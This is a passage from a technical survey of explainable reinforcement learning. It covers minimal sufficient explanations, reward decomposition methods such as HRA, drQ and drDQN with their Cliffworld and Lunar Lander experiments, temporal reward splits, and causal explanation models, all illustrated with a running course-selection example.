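To find it, we add advantages from the largest down until their sum exceeds $d$. The negative half answers the question of why the explanation needs all of these advantages. Let $v$ be the sum of the advantages in MSX⁺ without the smallest one. Then

$$\text{MSX}^- = \text{the smallest set } M \text{ with } \sum_{c \in M} -\Delta_c > v$$

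The disadvantages in MSX⁻ would outweigh the listed advantages if any one of those advantages were missing. If several sets tie for smallest, the one with the largest sum is used.

In the course example, $d$ is 4.8 + 3 = 7.8. Core credit alone contributes 8, which exceeds $d$, so MSX⁺ contains only core credit. Removing it from MSX⁺ leaves nothing, so $v$ is 0 and any single disadvantage is enough for MSX⁻. MSX⁻ therefore contains only elective credit, the larger of the two disadvantages. The student reads that Programming gains 8 in core credit and gives up 4.8 in elective credit.

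The MSE for the same choice needs two terms because it assumes the worst case for any term it leaves out. If it left out free time, it would count that difference as −4 instead of −3, and Programming would fall 0.8 behind. The MSX uses the actual −3, which puts Programming 0.2 ahead. Juozapaitis and colleagues say this worst-case assumption makes the MSE stricter and longer. Any set of components that suffices in the worst case also suffices with the actual values, so MSX⁺ can never be longer than an MSE built from the same components.

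The MSX in the example also has two entries, counting its negative half. Its advantage is that the student can see that the second entry counts against the action. But an MSX compares the action with only one alternative at a time, while an MSE shows that the action beats every alternative.

The MSX can also make a close decision look clear. Because it leaves out the loss of free time, it shows a gain of 8 against a loss of 4.8, a lead of 3.2 when the real lead is 0.2. This can happen whenever one advantage outweighs all the disadvantages combined, because $v$ is then 0 and MSX⁻ contains only one disadvantage, however many there are. A student whose decision has three components should look at the full RDX.

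The definition also has a small gap when one action is at least as good as the other on every component. Juozapaitis and colleagues describe both halves of the MSX as empty in that case, to indicate that the action is better in all respects. But $d$ is then 0 and an empty set also sums to 0, so the strict inequality still requires one advantage. Anyone who programs the method has to treat this case separately.

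### Three ways to learn the components

A planner can compute component values directly. A model-free agent has to learn them, and a natural way is to apply the Q-learning update to each component:

$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a') - Q_c(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

The difficulty lies in choosing the next action $a'$. Juozapaitis and colleagues compare three rules:

- Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) uses the action that is best for component $c$ alone.
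- Decomposed SARSA (drSARSA) uses the action the agent really takes next, including random moves it makes to explore.
- Decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ) uses the action with the highest total over all components.

The table shows the values each rule would converge to in the course example. The drSARSA values are for an agent that picks a course at random 10 per cent of the time in term 2, and so takes the worse one 5 per cent of the time.

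| Rule | First course | Core credit | Elective credit | Free time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | Programming | 8 | 4 | 3 | 15 |
| HRA | Statistics | 4 | 4.8 | 4 | 12.8 |
| drSARSA | Programming | 7.6 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 8.9 |
| drSARSA | Statistics | 0.2 | 4.56 | 3.9 | 8.66 |
| drQ | Programming | 8 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| drQ | Statistics | 0 | 4.8 | 4 | 8.8 |

HRA's totals are far too high because it values core credit as if the student takes Algorithms in term 2, but elective credit and free time as if the student takes Data Analysis. The student can only take one of them. HRA still recommends Programming, but by a margin of 2.2 instead of 0.2, and its RDX is +4 for core credit, −0.8 for elective credit and −1 for free time. The MSX would therefore show free time as the main disadvantage, when it is elective credit.

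Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (HRA), designed their method to speed up learning rather than to explain decisions. Each reward component usually depends on only a few features of the state, so a neural network can learn its value more easily than the total value. HRA achieved above-human scores at the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. They acknowledged that the sum of HRA's component values differs from the true Q-value and that the resulting policy is generally not optimal.

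*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) shows how badly HRA can go wrong. HRA adds up the maximum of each component, whereas the Bellman equation takes the maximum of the sum. The sum of the maxima is larger whenever the components favour different actions. Suppose an agent can either wait or end the game by collecting one of two rewards, each worth 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, collecting a reward is worth 10, but waiting appears to be worth 9 + 9 = 18, because each component's value includes its own reward one step later. The agent therefore waits forever. With two equal rewards, this happens at any discount factor above 0.5.

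Van Seijen and colleagues also tried valuing every component under a policy that acts at random. These values sum to the action's total value under that policy, since they all describe the same policy, but they would explain a random agent instead of the trained one. Laroche and colleagues add that an agent relying on them is too cautious near danger, because a random policy could easily enter it by accident.

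The drSARSA values have a milder version of this problem. They correctly describe the agent as it behaved during training, but engineers usually switch off exploration before deployment. The 0.2 in elective credit after Programming comes entirely from exploratory choices of Data Analysis, which the deployed agent never makes. Exploring less doesn't solve the problem, because an explanation also needs accurate values for the rejected action, which the agent can only learn by trying that action.

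### Why drQ gives the right components

Under drQ, every component learns its values by assuming the same next action, the one with the highest total. After Programming, that action is Algorithms, so the values for elective credit and free time also assume that Algorithms comes next. Juozapaitis and colleagues took this rule from work on several agents learning together, treating each reward type as an agent. Laroche and colleagues had proposed the same idea, which they called "empathic" planning, and showed that it leads to the global optimum if every component learns from the full state.

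An explanation needs each component to be correct, since wrong components can add up to a correct total. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that, when the values are stored in a table, each component $Q_c(s,a)$ converges with probability 1 to $Q_c^{\pi^*}(s,a)$, its value under the optimal policy. As in ordinary Q-learning, this requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates to add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number.

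The usual proof that Q-learning converges depends on updates that shrink the error by a fixed factor. This argument doesn't seem to work for a single component early in training, because the component's target depends on which action is best overall, and that action can keep changing while the other components are inaccurate. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that the shrinking begins after a finite number of updates and that the component's values then converge to the correct ones.

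The components are well defined only if the optimal policy is unique. Suppose the chance of passing Algorithms after Programming were 0.6. Algorithms and Data Analysis would then both be worth 6 in term 2, but Algorithms would provide 6 in core credit, while Data Analysis would provide 4 in elective credit and 2 in free time. The way the agent breaks the tie would therefore change the explanation but not the total.

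For problems too large for a table, Juozapaitis and colleagues extend the deep Q-network (DQN), a standard method that approximates Q-values with a neural network. Their version, drDQN, has a set of parameters $\theta_c$ for each component and a slightly older copy $\theta'_c$ that keeps the targets steady. From a stored step $(s_i, a_i, r_i, s'_i)$ it first finds the best next action overall:

$$a_i^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s'_i,a';\theta'_c)$$

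It then adjusts each component to reduce the squared error

$$\bigl(r_{c,i} + \gamma\, Q_c(s'_i,a_i^+;\theta'_c) - Q_c(s_i,a_i;\theta_c)\bigr)^2$$

If the step ended the episode, the target is just $r_{c,i}$. The theorem does not cover neural networks, so the evidence for drDQN comes from experiments.

### Cliffworld

The first experiment used Cliffworld, a grid with cliffs, a monster, gold bars and two treasures. The reward is −10 for falling off a cliff, 10 for a gold bar and 15 for the better treasure. An episode ends when the agent reaches a cliff, the monster or a treasure. The grid is small enough to calculate the exact component values, so Juozapaitis and colleagues could measure how accurate the explanations were.

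Both drDQN and the deep version of drSARSA learned the best route, and their component values ended up almost exactly right. HRA reached the cell directly below the treasure but then kept moving right, into the wall, until time ran out.

The component values showed why. HRA predicted about the same treasure reward for every action, but it also predicted gold for any action that did not end the episode. Its gold value was calculated as if the agent would go back to the cliffs, and its treasure value as if the agent would step up to the treasure, so bumping into the wall seemed to keep both rewards available. This is the endless waiting that Laroche and colleagues had described, and nobody could have diagnosed it from the total Q-values.

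Cliffworld offers much weaker evidence against drSARSA. The agent was still making random moves 10 per cent of the time at the end of training, yet the error in its components was close to zero. The objection that its values describe the wrong policy is correct in principle, but the mismatch had little effect here.

### Lunar Lander

In the second experiment, the agent had to land a spacecraft by firing a main engine and two side engines. It receives a reward of 100 for landing safely, a penalty of 100 for crashing and a small penalty for using fuel. The game also has shaping rewards, which designers add to guide an agent towards its goal. They depend on the craft's angle, its speed, its distance from the landing pad and whether its legs touch the ground. Juozapaitis and colleagues made each of these a separate component.

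The agents trained with drDQN and drSARSA landed reliably, but their decisions depended almost entirely on the shaping rewards. In one state near the pad, where avoiding a crash should matter most, the MSX for firing the main engine consisted of speed and distance from the pad, and the rewards for landing and crashing hardly mattered. This should worry a designer, who added the shaping rewards only to help the agents land safely.

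Van Seijen and colleagues mention potential-based shaping, which never changes the best policy. It adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward at each step, where $\Phi$ measures how promising a state is. If $\Phi$ is 0 at the end of the episode, the discounted sum of these terms is just $-\Phi(s)$ for the starting state $s$. This is the same for every action, so the bar for such a reward would have a height of zero. Tall shaping bars therefore mean that the shaping is of another kind or that the learned values are inaccurate.

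The small crash bar is harder to interpret because a Q-value assumes that the agent takes one action and then follows its policy. A good pilot who forgets to fire the engine for a fraction of a second can usually correct the mistake, so firing and not firing lead to similar chances of a crash. The crash component can therefore be almost the same for both actions at any single step, even when avoiding crashes strongly influences the agent's policy.

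HRA learned to crash quickly to avoid the penalties for fuel, speed and tilting. Its RDX showed that this was why it preferred doing nothing to firing the engine. Juozapaitis and colleagues also noticed that HRA predicted large positive values for components that can only be negative. They traced this to Adam, the optimizer that adjusts the network's parameters. Adam produced small positive errors early in training, and later updates amplified them by using the wrong values as targets. A designer who saw only the total would have been unlikely to find this error, since the total can be positive.

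### A tool for designing agents

Both experiments were demonstrations for experts. MacGlashan and colleagues develop this use further and treat decomposition mainly as a way to find out why training has gone wrong. They work with actor-critic agents, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates their Q-values. Engineers often use such agents when actions are continuous, like the force in a robot's joints, so an agent cannot compare them all one by one.

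Their recipe has three steps:

1. Give the critic one output for each reward component.
2. Update each output with its own reward, using the agent's usual learning rule.
3. Add up the outputs, with a weight for each component if desired, and improve the actor as before.

Value decomposition can be applied to soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular method that also rewards the agent for keeping its behaviour varied. This bonus becomes one more component. The simple version performed clearly worse than SAC over eight standard tasks, and two changes were needed to correct this. The first concerns how SAC guards against overestimates, which is by using the lower of two critics' estimates. The decomposed version has to choose the critic with the lower total instead of taking the lower value for each component. The second reconciles components whose updates pull the network in different directions.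 With both changes, the agent did slightly better than SAC on average, although its results varied more.

An RDX compares two particular actions, which is awkward when there are infinitely many. MacGlashan and colleagues instead measure a component's influence on the agent's current action $\bar a$:

$$I_i(s) = \lambda\,\bigl\lVert \nabla_{\bar a} Q(s,\bar a) - \nabla_{\bar a} Q_{\neg i}(s,\bar a)\bigr\rVert$$

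Here $Q_{\neg i}$ is the total without component $i$, $\nabla_{\bar a}$ is the direction in which a small change to the action raises the value fastest, and $\lambda$ is a fixed step size. Influence therefore measures how much the component changes the direction in which the actor would adjust its action. A component can make up much of the total and still have almost no influence if the agent receives the same amount of it whatever action it takes.

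In a test with a two-legged robot on difficult ground, the reward for moving forward had the most influence nearly all the time. The penalty for falling had the most influence when the robot almost fell into a pit and when it reached an obstacle it could not pass, where it preferred standing still to falling over. In Lunar Lander, the shaping rewards for position, angle and speed had a large influence, averaged over ten training runs. MacGlashan and colleagues suspect that the agent relies too much on these shaping rewards.

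A designer could act on such findings. In Lunar Lander, for example, the predicted landing reward stayed flat after touchdown when it should have changed. The simulator waits many steps before it gives the reward, and the agent's observations did not change during the wait, so they did not show how long the lander had been motionless. Adding that time to the observations improved the prediction.

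The second problem was that the predicted value of the crash penalty sometimes rose above zero. MacGlashan and colleagues forced it to stay negative, which made the explanations easier to interpret but did not improve the landings.

In the third example, the walking robot often learned to stand still because it discovered the penalty for falling long before the reward for walking. The influence measure showed that the penalty dominated early training. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore started the penalty at 1 per cent of its normal weight and raised it gradually, and the robot progressed faster. Their agents eventually solved both tasks without any of these repairs, so the diagnoses were useful but not essential.

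### When each reward arrives

Reward components show which kinds of reward an agent expects, but not when it expects to receive them. Ruggeri and colleagues split expected outcomes by time step, and *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) does the same for the reward that a deep Q-network predicts.

In an example of splitting value by time step, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 or down past four coins worth 1 each. With a discount factor of 0.95, flying up has a Q-value of 3.26 and flying down has 3.52. Split by time step, the values are [0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26] for up and [0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81] for down. Both routes collect 4 points in total, so the drone goes down only because the coins come sooner. A split by component would show that one route has coins and the other a chest, but the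 drone's owner would still not know that the discount determines the choice.

The network predicts the reward at each of the next $N$ steps separately, with one more output for all later reward. The reward expected three steps from now is the reward expected two steps after the next state, multiplied by the discount factor, so each output can be trained on its neighbour's prediction for the next state. Towers and colleagues found that training only the sum of the outputs did not produce the right sequence, since many sequences, like many sets of components, have the same sum.

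The researchers retrained existing agents for three Atari games instead of training new ones from scratch. The retrained agents scored about as well as the originals, and training was roughly 10 per cent slower. In Space Invaders, the agent predicted a reward every eight or nine steps, which fits how often it can hit an alien.

Another example, from the submarine game Seaquest, compares firing now with doing nothing. Firing has an advantage at first and a disadvantage soon after, and then the two sequences of expected rewards become almost identical. Towers and colleagues conclude that an agent that doesn't fire now will most likely fire a moment later. The total difference is small because the decision is easy to reverse, not because firing is unimportant. The crash bar in Lunar Lander may be small for the same reason, and splitting the rewards by time would help a designer check.

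Combining the two kinds of split is straightforward in the course example:

| Programming minus Statistics | Core credit | Elective credit | Free time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Term 2 | +8 | −4.8 | −2 | +1.2 |
| Both terms | +8 | −4.8 | −3 | +0.2 |

In term 1, programming falls short only in free time, and all the differences in credit come in term 2. Towers and colleagues leave this combination to future work.

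### Who names the components?

All of this assumes that someone has divided the reward into types that people understand. MacGlashan and colleagues reply that many reward functions are already sums. In their eight test tasks, the programs were adding up separate terms, so the researchers only had to pass those terms on. This is a fair answer for games and robots with carefully designed rewards, but it doesn't help when the environment provides a single score.

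The choice of components also affects the explanation. A university could treat all credit as one component. The RDX for Programming would then be +3.2 for credit and −3 for free time, and a student who values electives would not learn that choosing Programming means giving them up. Both versions are correct and add up to 0.2. The mathematics doesn't determine which one to use, because a reward can be split in infinitely many ways.

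Some researchers have tried to learn the components instead. *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (2019) looks for a way to split the reward so that pursuing one component does not also collect another. *RD2*, by Lin, Yang and colleagues, learns a split to help agents train on less data. According to *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021), its update uses the next action with the highest total value, as drQ's does.

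Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, learn components for explanation. Their R-Mask method is given only the total reward and learns several masks. Each mask keeps part of the game's screen and hides the rest, and the method predicts one share of the reward from each visible part. Training pushes the shares to add up to the true reward, the masks to keep as little as possible, and different masks to carry different information. It also makes the method insensitive to changes in irrelevant details such as the score display. A user can then see which objects correspond to which share of the reward.

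In the game Gopher, the player earns rewards for hitting a gopher and for filling its holes. The learned masks picked out the relevant objects, and the agent scored 14.5 on average, compared with 15.6 for an agent that knew the two rewards. Lu and colleagues also measured how often the agent would make the same decision if it saw only the parts of the state that the masks keep. It did so 85 per cent of the time in Gopher but only 66 per cent in Ms. Pac-Man, so the masks left out something that mattered in about a third of the Ms. Pac-Man decisions.

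Ms. Pac-Man is difficult because its rewards depend on each other: the player can eat ghosts only after eating an energy pill. A related method, Q-Mask, chooses actions from the masked state, but it needs to know the separate rewards in advance. R-Mask can learn the components, but a person still has to interpret them. After training, Lu and colleagues had to check by hand which component stood for the gopher.

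Language models can also name the reward components. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses several language models to answer questions about a trained agent. One of them rewrites the reward function's code to return several components and gives each a short name. If the new code causes an error, another model suggests a correction. The system then simulates the most likely future and adds up the components along the way, so the agent doesn't need retraining.

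Kim and colleagues demonstrated this on an agent that controls the water levels in four connected tanks. The reward has three parts: the error in one tank's level, the error in a second tank's level, and a small penalty for sudden changes to the pumps. When asked about the agent's long-term aim at one moment, the system replied that the agent was first correcting the second tank's level, while incurring some pump penalty, and would then balance all three parts. The answer is clear, but it was easy to produce because the original reward formula already adds up exactly these three parts.

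The system chose the right explanation tool for about 97 per cent of 90 test questions, but Kim and colleagues report no accuracy for the reward splits themselves. A simple partial check would be to confirm that the components add up to the original reward at every recorded step. This would catch faulty code but not a misleading component name. The simulation is also limited because it shows what probably happens next, whereas component Q-values show what the agent has learned to expect. An agent acts on its expectations even when they are wrong, and a simulation would never show a false one such as HRA's imaginary gold.

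Work on training language-model agents has also begun to split rewards, but to improve training rather than to explain decisions to people. A long task usually ends with a single score, which doesn't show which steps deserve the credit. In *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues (2026) have the model grade itself on a fixed list of subtasks and divide the score according to the grades. This raised results by 11.5 points on simulated science experiments and 9.8 points on a navigation game, but made no clear difference on two research and question-answering tasks. *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (2026) similarly reports better search rankings when each part of the system has its own reward.

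## What the action causes on the way to a reward

A reward difference explanation shows that Programming leads to 8 more in core credit than Statistics, but not how a programming course produces credit for a different course one term later. Presumably it teaches a skill that makes Algorithms easier to pass, but neither the frequencies nor the reward components include that skill.

Madumal and colleagues build their explanations from causal links like this one. They argue that people understand the world through causes and effects, so a program should explain itself to people in those terms, though they present this inference as plausible rather than proven. Causal models also let people think about counterfactuals, events that could have happened but did not, and every "why not?" question concerns such an event. The earlier methods for MDPs, including those of Khan and colleagues and Juozapaitis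 and colleagues, do not use a causal model. A program can give an explanation that has the right form but names the wrong causes, so the source of the causal model matters a lot.

### Structural causal models

They start from the structural causal model, which Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed to define causes and explanations mathematically. Exogenous variables take their values from outside the model. Each endogenous variable $X$ has an equation $F_X$ that computes its value from the variables that directly influence it. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect turns the equations into a graph.

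A follow-up by the same researchers, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), illustrates this with a robot that delivers coffee. Rain is exogenous, because nothing the robot does affects it. Whether the user has coffee is endogenous, and it depends on whether the robot has coffee and whether it is in the right place. A set of facts is an actual cause of an event if the event would not have happened in some situation where those facts were different. Here, the two facts about the robot together cause the user to have coffee. An explanation includes only the causes that the listener doesn't already know, so a user who can see the robot at the door only needs to be told that it has coffee.

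### Adding the agent's actions

In a game, how one variable affects another depends on what the agent does. In their action influence model, Madumal and colleagues therefore label every arrow with an action and write a separate equation $F_{X.A}$ for each variable $X$ and each action $A$ that influences it. The rewards are the variables without outgoing arrows.

Their main example is a simplified version of StarCraft II, in which the agent can build supply depots, build barracks, train marines or attack. Nine variables describe the state. The number of army units depends on the numbers of depots and barracks, but only when the agent trains marines:

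$$\text{army units} = F_{\text{army units}.\text{train}}(\text{depots},\ \text{barracks})$$

The rewards are the enemy units and enemy buildings that the agent has destroyed. Producing an explanation takes three phases:

1. A person draws the graph, deciding which variables influence which under each action.
2. While the agent trains, it stores every step as a state, an action, a reward and a next state. A regression method fits the equations to random samples of these steps. Each step updates only the equations of the action the agent took, so a step in which it built a depot improves the equation for depots and leaves the rest alone.
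3. When someone asks about an action, the program follows the arrows from that action to the rewards and fills in the current values.

The second phase resembles learning a full model of the game, a difficult task that model-free agents avoid. Madumal and colleagues reply that they learn only the equations in the graph and an approximation is good enough for an explanation.

### From a supply depot to a destroyed building

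The chain for building a supply depot runs from depots to army units and from there to destroyed units and destroyed buildings. A complete explanation lists every variable on the chain with its value. On a large graph this could overwhelm the listener, so Madumal and colleagues define a minimally complete explanation, which keeps three parts:

- the variable that the action changes directly, as the immediate reason
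- the reward variables at the end
- the variables just before the rewards, which give the goal in terms that people can understand

Madumal and colleagues emphasize goals because the psychologists McClure and Hilton found that goals matter most when people explain actions. In the depot example the two explanations are identical, because the chain is too short to leave anything out. They acknowledge that other rules for shortening a chain are possible, such as leaving out what the listener already knows.

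To answer "why not build barracks?", the program constructs a second chain for the alternative and keeps only the differences. In the example, the agent has 12 workers, 1 supply depot, 2 barracks and 22 army units, and has destroyed 10 units and 7 buildings. The contrasting case differs only in having 3 depots. The resulting explanation is that building a depot is more desirable, to have more depots, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

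This sentence leaves out the numbers 1 and 3, which are the most useful details. A player who heard that the agent would build barracks if it had 3 depots could tell when the advice would change.

It is also unclear where the 3 comes from. Under the formal definition, variables before the alternative action keep their current values, and the equations simulate those after it. Depots are not on the chain that starts with barracks, so this simulation cannot turn 1 depot into 3. Madumal and colleagues also describe the contrasting case informally, as the "optimal" conditions for choosing the alternative. The 3 is probably what the equation for depots predicts from the number of workers, treated as a target that the agent has not yet reached. Anyone who programs the method first has to decide how to compute this value.

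### A graph for the two courses

In the course example, the graph for Programming is a single line with a label on one arrow:

$$\text{Programming} \rightarrow \text{programming skill} \xrightarrow{\ \text{take Algorithms}\ } \text{pass in Algorithms} \rightarrow \text{core credit}$$

Let $k$ be 1 if the student has programming skill and 0 if not. The chance of passing Algorithms is then $0.4 + 0.4k$, and the expected core credit is 10 times that chance. The student would read: "Take Programming to gain programming skill, because the goal is to pass Algorithms and earn core credit." Unlike a frequency or a reward component, this explains why the chance is 0.8 after Programming and 0.4 after Statistics. If the graph had another variable between skill and pass, such as homework marks, the complete explanation would include it and the minimally complete one would not.

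The graph also needs an arrow from Programming to free time, so a program that follows every path to a reward will list free time as a second goal of taking Programming. The minimal sufficient explanation has the same fault.

A harder problem is that the MDP's four variables do not include skill. Someone would have to measure it or use "has taken Programming" as a proxy. With the proxy, the equation fits the data equally well whatever the designer calls the variable. The pass rates in Khan and colleagues' adviser come from the records of past students. If keen students tend to choose Programming and would have passed Algorithms anyway, the arrow from skill to pass is too strong, and fitting the equation will not reveal the error. This matters less for an agent that collects its own experience, since its choices depend only on the state it observes.

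### Predicting the agent's next action

Madumal and colleagues tested their models by using them to predict what an agent would do next. They reasoned that a model too inaccurate for this would be of no use to a person. They also ran a study with 120 people, half of whom saw explanations from the StarCraft model. The prediction rule computes, for every equation, how far the predicted value of its variable is from the current value $x$:

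$$\text{predicted action} = \text{the } A \text{ in the equation with the largest } \bigl|F_{X.A}(s) - x\bigr|$$

The idea is that a well-trained agent takes the action with the biggest impact. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for three ways of fitting the equations. The last column comes from *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, which instead trained a small decision tree to imitate the agent's choices.

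| Task | Number of actions | Linear regression | Regression tree | Neural network | Tree imitating the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 2 | 83.8 | 81.6 | 86.0 | 96.8 |
| MountainCar | 3 | 69.7 | 57.8 | 69.6 | 88.7 |
| Taxi | 6 | 68.2 | 74.2 | 67.9 | 82.4 |
| Lunar Lander | 4 | 68.4 | 63.7 | 72.1 | 72.8 |
| BipedalWalker | 4 | 56.9 | 56.4 | 56.7 | 68.0 |
| StarCraft II | 4 | 94.7 | 91.8 | 91.4 | 97.4 |

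Linear regression was usually good enough, and in StarCraft it trained in 0.14 seconds, compared with 3.33 seconds for the neural network. Madumal and colleagues attribute the high StarCraft score to the game's clear causal structure, but concede that they assumed its equations were linear. The method performed worst on BipedalWalker because it cannot handle continuous actions accurately.

The percentages are hard to compare because random guessing would be right half the time in CartPole but only a sixth of the time in Taxi. The 74.2 per cent in Taxi is therefore arguably the better result. Always guessing the agent's most frequent action would be a stricter baseline, but Madumal and colleagues do not report its accuracy.

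The rule is crude because it uses only the changes one step ahead and compares changes in variables that have different units. In term 1 of the course example, Programming raises programming skill from 0 to 1 and free time from 0 to 1. Statistics raises statistical skill from 0 to 1 and free time from 0 to 2. The rule predicts Statistics because the increase of 2 in free time is the largest change, but the agent takes Programming.

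A low score could therefore mean that the rule is poor even though the equations are accurate. The imitating tree predicted better in all six tasks, though only slightly in Lunar Lander. A more basic reason to prefer the tree, given in the follow-up, is that the equations model the environment and not the agent's policy.

### Who draws the graph?

The most common objection to action influence models is that someone has to supply the graph. Madumal and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but argue that deciding which way the influences run is much easier than writing down how the whole environment works, and that the decision can be checked against the data. This seems fair for nine variables in a familiar game, but it is less convincing for a task that nobody understands well, which is where people most need explanations.

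*Causal Explanations for Stochastic Sequential Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses simulation instead of the graph. The system needs only a probabilistic model that predicts future states. It samples alternative versions of events from this model and ranks the causes that stand out.

Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, keep the graph but learn it from the agent's experience. The possible causes are the current state variables and the action, and the possible effects are the next values of the state variables. The method tests every pair and draws an arrow from cause $u_i$ to effect $v_j$ if they are still related once all other possible causes $u_{-i}$ are held fixed:

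$$u_i \rightarrow v_j \iff u_i \not\perp v_j \mid u_{-i}$$

The test has to hold the others fixed because the way the agent chooses actions creates misleading correlations. Suppose an agent trains marines whenever the clock passes five minutes. The time then predicts the number of marines, but the relation disappears if we compare only steps with the same action. Yu and colleagues prove that the test finds the correct arrows if the new values are independent of each other given their causes, and if every independence in the data reflects the real structure rather than a coincidence.

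The result is one graph for all actions, whereas an action influence model needs to know which arrows matter for each action. The obvious solution is to split the data by action and run the tests on each part, but this leaves little data per action and is impossible when actions are continuous. Yu and colleagues instead predict each variable with a neural network that gives a weight to each of its causes:

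$$\alpha_i^j = \frac{\exp(k_i^\top q^j)}{1 + \sum_{i'} \exp(k_{i'}^\top q^j)}$$

The vector $k_i$ is a learned label for state variable $i$, and the network computes $q^j$ from the action, so the weight depends on the action and not on the state's current values. The weight measures how much variable $j$ relies on variable $i$ when the agent takes that action. The method drops arrows whose weight is below a threshold.

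In an artificial environment full of misleading correlations, this approach classified 99.3 per cent of the action-specific links correctly. Splitting the data by action achieved 97.0 per cent, and using the weights without the independence tests achieved 90.0 per cent. On a StarCraft task, one explanation based on the weights alone was that the number of supply depots naturally grows with time.

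### Six marines, four steps later

To explain an action, Yu and colleagues simulate the most likely next few steps under the agent's policy, join the graphs of those steps and highlight every path from the current state to a reward. They demonstrate this on a StarCraft task where the agent gets 1 point for every marine it produces. The complete explanation for building supply depots begins with depots rising from 7 to 11 and money falling from 505 to 330. Barracks then increase from 1 to 3 and later to 6, and after four steps there are 6 marines, worth 6 points. The minimally complete explanation is only that building depots will eventually raise the number of marines from 0 to 6.

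The depots matter because the game does not allow barracks without one, but the short version leaves out the barracks. Someone who has never played StarCraft would not understand how a depot leads to marines. Both versions also overstate the effect of the depots, because they leave out the agent's later actions of building the barracks and the marines. The sentence about Programming has the same gap, because skill leads to a pass only if the student then takes Algorithms. The follow-up by Madumal and colleagues adds such later actions in what it calls opportunity chains.

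A learned graph can also be incomplete. In StarCraft, more workers bring in more money, but the method found no arrow from workers to money. Yu and colleagues explain that the agent had not tried building workers often enough to reveal the connection. In Lunar Lander, they also found no causes for whether the craft comes to rest, because the trained policy gave too few chances to observe them.

As an agent's behavior improves, its experience contains less information about the alternatives. In the course example, if every student follows the optimal policy, only those who took Programming ever take Algorithms. The data then include no one who attempted Algorithms without the skill, so no test could detect that the skill makes a difference.

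In the StarCraft task, the missing arrow from workers to money is wrong about the game, but it may still explain the agent's behaviour. The agent trained partly on steps simulated by the same causal model, and an agent whose model lacks that link has little reason to build workers. Although models for explanation are often too inaccurate to train an agent with, Yu and colleagues' agents learned about as well as those trained with ordinary dense networks, which use every variable to predict every other. Graphs with fewer arrows are easier to read but somewhat less accurate.

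The method no longer needs a person to draw the arrows, but someone must still define the variables, which limits what an explanation can include. The StarCraft interface provides hundreds of variables, too many for the tests, so Yu and colleagues reduced the state to six, including workers, barracks and money. They also wrote simple rules for details such as where to place a building. They name the need to define variables by hand as the main weakness and suggest learning them from raw observations in future work.

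### Using the planner's own equations

If the agent plans with a known MDP, a causal graph already exists. Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that a planner calculates its decision from transition probabilities, rewards and the values of later states. The Bellman equation determines which of these numbers depend on which, so the calculation is a structural causal model. Its arrows run from distant rewards back to the present decision, the opposite direction from the arrows in Madumal and colleagues' model, which start at the action. A second model in the paper connects the current state's variables to the action under a fixed policy.

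Nashed and colleagues adapt Halpern and Pearl's definition of a cause. A set of facts $X$ is a cause of the decision if changing $X$, possibly along with some other facts $W$, would change the decision, while changing $W$ or any part of it without changing $X$ would not. The responsibility of $X$ is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{1+|W|}$$

where $|W|$ is the number of other facts that have to change. A fact that can reverse the decision by itself has a responsibility of 1, and one that needs help from one other fact has 1/2.

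The MeanRESP algorithm averages this over many possible changes. If changing one fact alone can reverse the decision, that fact's score in the basic version is the share of its possible values that do so. The table shows these scores for the four pass chances in the course example, where each can be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.

| Chance of passing | Value in the model | Values that make Statistics better | Score |
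|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms after Programming | 0.8 | 0 to 0.7 | 0.73 |
| Data Analysis after Statistics | 0.6 | 0.7 to 1 | 0.36 |
| Algorithms after Statistics | 0.4 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.27 |
| Data Analysis after Programming | 0.5 | none | 0 |

A student could use this ranking to decide which number to question first, but the scores depend on which values are considered possible. If each chance can be wrong by at most 0.1, the first two tie at 0.33 and the third falls to 0. These scores are more relevant to a student who trusts the model roughly but not exactly.

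The same algorithm can look for causes among the state variables, the rewards or the transition probabilities, and a related search finds the future states that contribute most to the decision. Nashed and colleagues demonstrate this on a robot that has to reach one of several goals before it breaks down. When a repair lost the robot 1 point, the rewards of two goals caused it to turn left at a junction, with scores of 0.55 and 0.30. When a repair gained it 2 points, only the reward that had scored 0.55 was still a cause. The robot could now collect points forever by repairing itself repeatedly, so the other goal no longer mattered. A designer who saw a goal disappear from the list of causes would have a good reason to check the reward for repairs.

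An exact calculation requires checking an enormous number of combinations, and its running time grows steeply with the number of variables. Sampling the combinations is much faster. Nashed and colleagues prove that sampling never produces a false cause, although it can miss a real one.

This framework needs no hand-drawn graph, partly because it addresses a different question. It can show the student that the 0.8 matters most, but not that the 0.8 comes from programming skill, because skill does not appear in the planner's equations. The method also needs the model to identify which rewards or probabilities caused the action. For an agent that has only a neural network, it can identify only which state variables did.

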